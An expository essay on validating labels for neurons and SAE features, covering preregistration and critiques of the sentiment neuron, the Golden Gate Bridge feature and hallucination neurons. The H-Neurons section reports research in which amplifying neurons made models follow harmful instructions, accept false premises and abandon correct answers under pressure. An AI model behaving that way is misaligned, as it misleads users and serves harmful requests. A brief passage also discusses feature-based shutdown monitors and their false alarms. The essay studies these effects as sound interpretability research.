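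Choosing among labels also can't help if they are all wrong in the same way, which is likely when the labelling model is shown only top exemplars, the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top exemplars were often concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responded to. Labels written from a random sample of activations covered more, but sometimes described the strongest activations less well. Taking equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the activation range could make labels too broad to be informative. There may be no best way to choose examples for writing labels, but the test should still cover the whole range.

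Most of a neuron's effect on the network can come from activations weaker than those in its top exemplars. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly (0.03% of the dataset) accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, so a label based on its top images would leave out the animals.

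Automated labels do poorly when tested across the whole range of activations. In the 2025 version of their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues used five methods to label 100 random neurons from each of two image networks. For each label, two raters judged whether it fitted each of 90 images. The estimated correlation between the label and the neuron's activation averaged between 0.12 and 0.19, depending on the method. Rater errors probably lowered these figures, but the "chess" label, with its 15%, would have scored 0.33.

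The method Oikarinen and Weng developed did best of the five. It was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, which may explain its success, but its lead is less certain than the averages suggest. Some of the results combine the raters' answers with those of SigLIP, an image model that the winning method also used to write its labels. Without SigLIP's answers, the lead shrinks, with scores of 0.178 against 0.158 for the next-best method in one network and 0.151 against 0.123 in the other, and standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

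In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) try to improve labels by showing the labelling model near misses as well as strongly activating images. For each strongly activating image, they find the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below average. In one case, almost all of a unit's top images contained a spider, and other methods labelled the unit "spider" or "garden spider". The near misses contained spiders and insects but no webs, and the new method chose "spider web".

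Showing the model near misses as well as top images made the labels more varied. Of 600 labels for 200 units, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 for top images alone. The labels' correlation with activations on held-out images rose for all but one of the labelling models tested, by more than 18% in the best case.

A larger comparison by Bouanani and colleagues found more modest gains. They added newly written labels to a fixed list of candidates and used several methods to choose among them. They then generated pictures of each chosen label and measured how strongly the unit responded. Adding labels based only on top images raised the response by 8% on average, and adding labels based on near misses raised it by 10%, so most of the gain came from having more candidates. This measure tends to favour narrow labels because it doesn't account for what else activates the unit. The correlation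 for their own method on held-out photographs barely changed, from 0.253 to 0.257.

Near misses can also cause the method to choose a wrong label. The near misses for an elephant unit were other animals from the same habitat. The method removed what they had in common with elephants, including most of what makes an elephant an animal, and labeled the unit "elephant tree", which is a plant. A weaker version of the correction gave "African elephant". Bouanani and colleagues chose the 200 units with the highest average activation, so these results may not hold for a random sample of units.

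### What preregistration has achieved elsewhere

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings turned out to be false positives. They had often decided which observations to exclude or which measures to combine after seeing their data. Leavitt and Morcos warn that judging pictures of units by eye gives interpretability researchers the same kind of freedom. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists preregistration among psychology's reforms, along with larger samples and corrections for multiple tests, and argues that interpretability needs safeguards of its own.

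Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) say in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* that preregistration reduces such practices and makes successful replications more common, though they don't quantify either effect. They also say it makes studies with null results easier to find, but not more likely to be published.

The main drawback of preregistration is the planning it requires, because researchers have to settle their analysis before they know what the data look like. Besançon and colleagues suggest running a pilot study first, since nobody can delete a registration after submitting it. Preregistration also doesn't make a bad study good. It is still rare in visualization research, and Miriah Meyer, one of Besançon's co-authors, argued that it could harm design work by imposing standards meant for testing hypotheses.

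In a small trial included in the paper, Besançon and colleagues preregistered a procedure for having ChatGPT summarise a panel discussion, including the wording of the prompts. They had to add an instruction to one prompt, and they reported the change. The summary left out important arguments, so they called it "clearly insufficient" and wrote their own account as well. The preregistered plan and the reported change let readers see what had gone wrong and how the researchers responded.

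A registered report goes further, because reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data and can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Besançon and colleagues think this would be hard to fit into the yearly cycle of visualization conferences. Machine learning researchers also publish much of their work at conferences, so they would face the same difficulty.

### Has anyone preregistered a label?

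No published study appears to have preregistered labels for individual units and then tested them. Machine learning researchers routinely keep test data separate, which prevents the simplest kind of circular scoring, but a separate test set doesn't show how many labels, prompts or pass marks someone tried before reporting a result.

The closest case is *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, which preregistered tests of the scoring process rather than of the labels. Before running two sets of follow-up experiments, including some on 400 neurons, the researchers wrote down rules for interpreting the results, and they later added the outcomes without editing the rules. The paper lists analyses that were not preregistered. It also reports that a first attempt at one measurement, on 8 features and 8 snippets, gave 0.138, compared with 0.082 on all the features. The researchers plan to release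 the preregistration file with their code, but a public record posted before the experiments would have let readers check the dates.

Many interpretability researchers would object that nobody can preregister exploration. They often find a unit by accident, while browsing or debugging something else, and have no hypothesis until they see its exemplars. Requiring a plan before anyone looked at exemplars would have prevented much of the field's best work.

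The objection is right about exploration, but only the confirming step needs a plan. The researcher can spend weeks browsing her newspaper SAE, change her mind about unit 1,407 ten times, and write nothing down until she has a label she believes. She then needs an afternoon to record the label and its predictions, and some text she hasn't used. Fresh text is easy for her to get, whereas a psychologist may have to recruit another hundred people. Besançon and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing preregistration as "a plan, not a prison". If she decides not to run the test, she can still publish the label as a candidate.

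Nobody will write a page for each of 16,384 features, but a researcher can preregister one procedure for all of them by fixing the code, the prompts, the data split and the pass mark. Some labels will still pass by chance. If every label were right 60% of the time and needed at least 70 correct predictions out of 100, about 400 of the 16,384 would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the same point about searching thousands of features for a match with some variable. The researcher should therefore report the expected number of false passes beside the actual number of passes, and retest any feature she wants to discuss individually.

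### Keeping track of labels after publication

A preregistered test is most useful if other people can find the result, including when the label fails. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for such information. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

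Researchers could use the platform to post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial findings that don't fit into a paper, and others could respond at any time. Practices that proved useful would become shared guidelines. Lan and colleagues already suggest some, such as testing on random or complete data and reporting the failures to counter cherry-picking. They cite a shared standard in biology that sets out the minimum researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that the platform will be little use unless enough people take part.

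They also want to record which claims depend on which others. Suppose a later paper explains how a model writes court reports and relies on the label "punishment" for unit 1,407. If the label fails its test, readers of that paper need to know, but at present they would probably find out only if they read both papers.

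## Three published claims put through the checks

Readers can ask many of the same questions about published papers. Three well-known claims make good test cases because others have since published detailed criticism of each. The claims are about a neuron for sentiment, an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and neurons for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model.

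### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a one-layer LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, roughly one character. They then trained a classifier to tell from the network's 4,096 units whether a review was positive or negative, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. One unit contributed noticeably more to the classification than the others.

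They tested this unit on IMDB film reviews. A single cut-off on its activation at the end of each review classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

Choosing the best of 4,096 units overstates how good that unit is, because of regression to the mean, but luck can't explain a result this high. If every unit were useless and the test had only 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, the best unit would score about 56% by chance.

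The evidence also goes well beyond the unit's top exemplars. The six reviews that Radford and colleagues print in colour come from a set of 100 chosen for high contrast, so they probably look tidier than most. But a histogram of the unit's activations on IMDB reviews has two peaks, one mostly for negative reviews and one mostly for positive ones. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value while the network generated reviews, the text became mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, such as "Great little item."

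Their boldest claim was that this one number represents "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron:

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
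| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences from film reviews) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

On every dataset, the other 4,095 units together outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Removing the neuron never reduced performance by more than 0.7 percentage points.

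"Almost all information" could mean that the neuron predicts sentiment nearly as well as the whole network, or that the rest of the network contains little information about sentiment. The first meaning is roughly right for IMDB, the only dataset for which Radford and colleagues gave the neuron's own accuracy. It is less accurate for the Stanford sentences, where a classifier using only the neuron makes 39% more errors than one using every unit. The second is wrong, because the rest of the network can replace the neuron almost completely.

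Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. Those classifiers had an advantage, since each used 100 units instead of one. It is fairer to compare the sentiment neuron with other single neurons, and Donnelly and Roegiest found some that rivalled it.

One of their findings strengthens the original claim. When they retrained the network from scratch, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, with positive and negative reversed. Few claims about single units have passed this test.

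"How positive the latest words are" may be a better label for the sentiment neuron than "whether the review is positive". When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging each unit's values over the whole sentence, instead of taking only the last value, almost entirely prevented the drop. They didn't run the test on the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues had already described it as tracking the local sentiment of a review as the network processes the text.

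The neuron deserves its fame because, on its own, it can tell positive reviews from negative ones with 85% to 91% accuracy, and changing it changes the text the network generates. But the paper should have said that one unit carries much of the information about sentiment, and that the other units carry most of it too. Neither study tested the neuron on text other than reviews, or checked whether fixing the value of another unit that carries sentiment information would change the generated text in the same way.

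### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a publicly available Anthropic language model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million activated at least once in a test on ten million tokens. Feature 31,164,353 became the best known because essentially all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

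The researchers say they picked this feature and three others for their straightforward interpretations, and that the four are meant only to show that interpretable features exist, not to be representative. With 12 million candidates to choose from, though, a clean list of examples is weak evidence even for that claim. For their broader claim, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that the feature labels predicted new activations significantly better on average than the neuron labels did.

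They therefore looked at the whole range of activations. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations all fitted the label well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. Some weaker activations were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, or about similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

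Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The model may use weak activations to represent low confidence, or the feature may respond a little to anything related to the bridge. The SAE may not have separated neighbouring features properly. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its author estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. The median activation got the lowest rating, "irrelevant". The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which is accurate in extreme cases and misleading otherwise. But it accepts that very strong activations correspond to the bridge.

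One commenter agreed that nobody should interpret a feature from its maximum activation alone, but said that the strength of an activation matters. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions, but less than removing strong ones does. The commenter suggested weighting each activation by its strength.

Weighting each token by its activation can change the result a lot. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens (the numbers are invented). Its average activation is 5 on the 80 tokens where the text is about the bridge and 0.2 on the other 920. Text about the bridge then accounts for 8% of the active tokens but 68% of the total activation (400/584).

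Both figures would be correct, and which one matters depends on how the feature will be used. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature is active. Weak activations on other things would cause constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

The steering experiment is the best evidence for the label. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had based the label on text where the feature was active, but ran the experiment in conversations where it was otherwise inactive, so the result confirmed a prediction based on the label in a new situation.

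But a feature at ten times its maximum is far outside its normal range, so the experiment can't show what weak activations do. The post suggests trying a tenth of the maximum instead. Steering a neighbouring feature equally hard, such as the same SAE's feature for Alcatraz, would also help. If that also made Claude talk about the bridge, the effect would be less specific than it looks.

A label can also be wrong because the feature stays inactive on some text about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues say they found this harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In each example they show, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This makes it very unlikely that the feature responds only to the English words, but the opening of an encyclopaedia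 article is a very clear reference, so the check doesn't show whether the feature responds to less obvious ones. The post proposes searching a large collection of text for the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation for each occurrence.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for the general public, describes a combination of neurons that "activates when it encounters a mention (or a picture)" of the bridge. The Wikipedia check and the examples with pictures support this wording, but only for a few clear cases. When the combination is active, the model usually isn't reading about the bridge, though many readers of the announcement will assume it is.

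The word "the" in "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" is slightly too strong, because an SAE with a different number of features might have had a less specific bridge feature or several narrower ones. In the smallest of the three SAEs, a feature for tourist attractions responds to the bridge along with the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. A feature for San Francisco in that SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

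The narrow claim holds up well. When this feature is strongly active, the text almost always refers to the bridge, and forcing the feature's activation even higher makes Claude talk about the bridge. The name is fine as a nickname, but anyone who uses it as a description should give the activation level above which the description applies. The remaining measurements are how often the feature misses a mention of the bridge and what the model does with the many weak activations.

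### Hallucination neurons

In the third case, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to choose the neurons rather than reading their exemplars. This removes the risk of seeing a false theme in a list of exemplars, but not the risks that come from selection.

They asked language models trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was giving its answer, and trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether the answer was false. Its training minimised

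prediction error + λ Σ |θⱼ|,

where θⱼ is the weight on neuron j, and λ sets how costly it is to use more or larger weights. This penalty, called L1, reduces most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons that kept positive weights "H-Neurons". They usually made up less than 0.1% of a model's neurons.

The choice of λ also affected which neurons qualified. Gao and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on separate data and the model's performance on trivia questions with the chosen neurons suppressed. If suppressing the neurons does little damage on trivia questions, this is partly because the researchers chose λ to favor that result.

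On new questions, classifiers that used these neurons beat classifiers that used the same number of random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons, across six models and four datasets. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the chosen neurons scored 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%. The paper nevertheless says that the chosen neurons did better "across all models and evaluation settings". Random neurons are also easy to beat, because the chosen neurons were selected for predicting false answers.

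Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and a medical version called MedGemma 4B. Each has 348,160 neurons of this kind, and the classifiers kept between two and ten. Because there were far more neurons than questions, a classifier could fit its training data perfectly even if every neuron was noise, so only results on new questions count. On new questions, Gemma's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for questions from web searches. Guessing would give 0.5, so the neurons do carry information about false answers.

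Cavus and colleagues then ran five diagnostics to find out whether these particular neurons were special:

| Question | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|
| Do neurons outside the set behave in nearly the same way? | 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set |
| Does resampling the training data lead to the same neurons? | Average overlap between selections of 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset |
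| Does a different penalty lead to the same neurons? | 0% to 25% of them, depending on the dataset |
| Does suppressing them change trivia accuracy more than suppressing random neurons from the same layers? | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons |
| Do different datasets lead to the same neurons? | Trivia and biomedical questions shared four, trivia and web questions one, biomedical and web questions none |

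The first three results probably have the same cause. Suppose two neurons always have identical activations, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same whether the classifier puts all the weight on the first neuron, all on the second, or half on each, so the choice is arbitrary. When neurons are merely similar, small chance variations in the data can determine which one the classifier keeps. The L2 penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is 1 if one neuron has all the weight and only 0.5 if they share it equally. L2 therefore spreads the weight across similar neurons and can produce a very different ranking.

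An overlap of 0.45 means, for example, that two lists of eight neurons share five. If a researcher published the first list as "the hallucination neurons", someone who repeated the work on slightly different questions might get a list with three different neurons.

The fourth diagnostic gives the weakest support for the original claim, although Cavus and colleagues interpret it as a confirmation. Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy significantly, but their significance test compared this with the unmodified model, not with suppressing random neurons. On trivia, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy more than half as much as suppressing the chosen ones. In MedGemma, on biomedical questions, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8.

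It's also unclear what a drop in accuracy means here. If these neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should lead to fewer false answers. But the scoring counted a refusal as incorrect, so accuracy could have fallen because the model made more false statements, declined to guess more often, or generally worked less well. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which would be consistent with general damage, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for such damage.

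Gao and colleagues used more direct measures. They multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, believed misleading text, gave up correct answers when challenged, or followed harmful instructions. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. They concluded that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. These results are stronger evidence of an effect than the small changes in accuracy, but the same comparison with random neurons from the same layers would be useful too.

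The overlap between datasets is harder to judge. If every neuron were equally likely to be selected, a list of ten and a list of eight would share about 0.0002 neurons on average, so the four shared by the trivia and biomedical lists would be far too many to be a coincidence. But if some neurons vary much more than others, classifiers for quite different properties might select them too. Cavus and colleagues could check this by training a classifier to predict something unrelated, such as whether the answer is a person's name, and comparing the lists.

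A classifier can also work on a new dataset when a new search on that dataset would select different neurons. Gemma's trivia classifier scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, higher than its score on trivia, but the biomedical classifier scored only 0.63 on trivia and 0.65 on web questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much less transfer between more varied tasks. They trained classifiers on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code in five models. The classifiers scored an average of 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. The finance task was to judge the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task was to spot security flaws. Most people wouldn't call a missed security flaw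 a hallucination. The results may therefore show only that different kinds of mistake involve different neurons.

The selection method also can't rule out a serious alternative to the original label, which is that the neuron responds to unfamiliar subjects. Questions that a model always gets wrong are usually about more obscure things than questions it always gets right, so such a neuron would predict false answers very well. A researcher could separate the two labels by comparing true and false answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues both made this impossible by discarding the questions that the model answered correctly between one and nine times out of ten. Reading some exemplars might also help, as long as nobody treated them as proof.

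Cavus and colleagues say that their findings "refine rather than refute" the original claim. This is fair for prediction, since small sets of neurons do predict false answers to new factual questions, and this carries over between datasets to some extent. But many other sets would probably predict them about as well, so "a set of neurons that predicts false answers" is a better description than "the hallucination neurons". We need a better test against random neurons to tell whether these neurons cause hallucinations or have a specific effect on compliance. Nobody has yet tested the recurring neurons one at a time. Cavus and colleagues propose starting with one in layer 16 because it appeared in both models.

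### Questions to ask about a published label

1. How many units did the researchers search, counting every layer, network and SAE they tried?
2. How did they choose this unit, and did they measure it again on data that played no part in the choice?
3. Does the label still fit when the unit is weakly active, and what share of its activations are weak?
4. What did they compare the unit with? Random units from the same layer are a start, and the next-best unit is a harder test.
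5. Did they test the label on new inputs, in both directions and against a serious rival?
6. What is the strongest sentence that the answers support, and does the paper's abstract go further?
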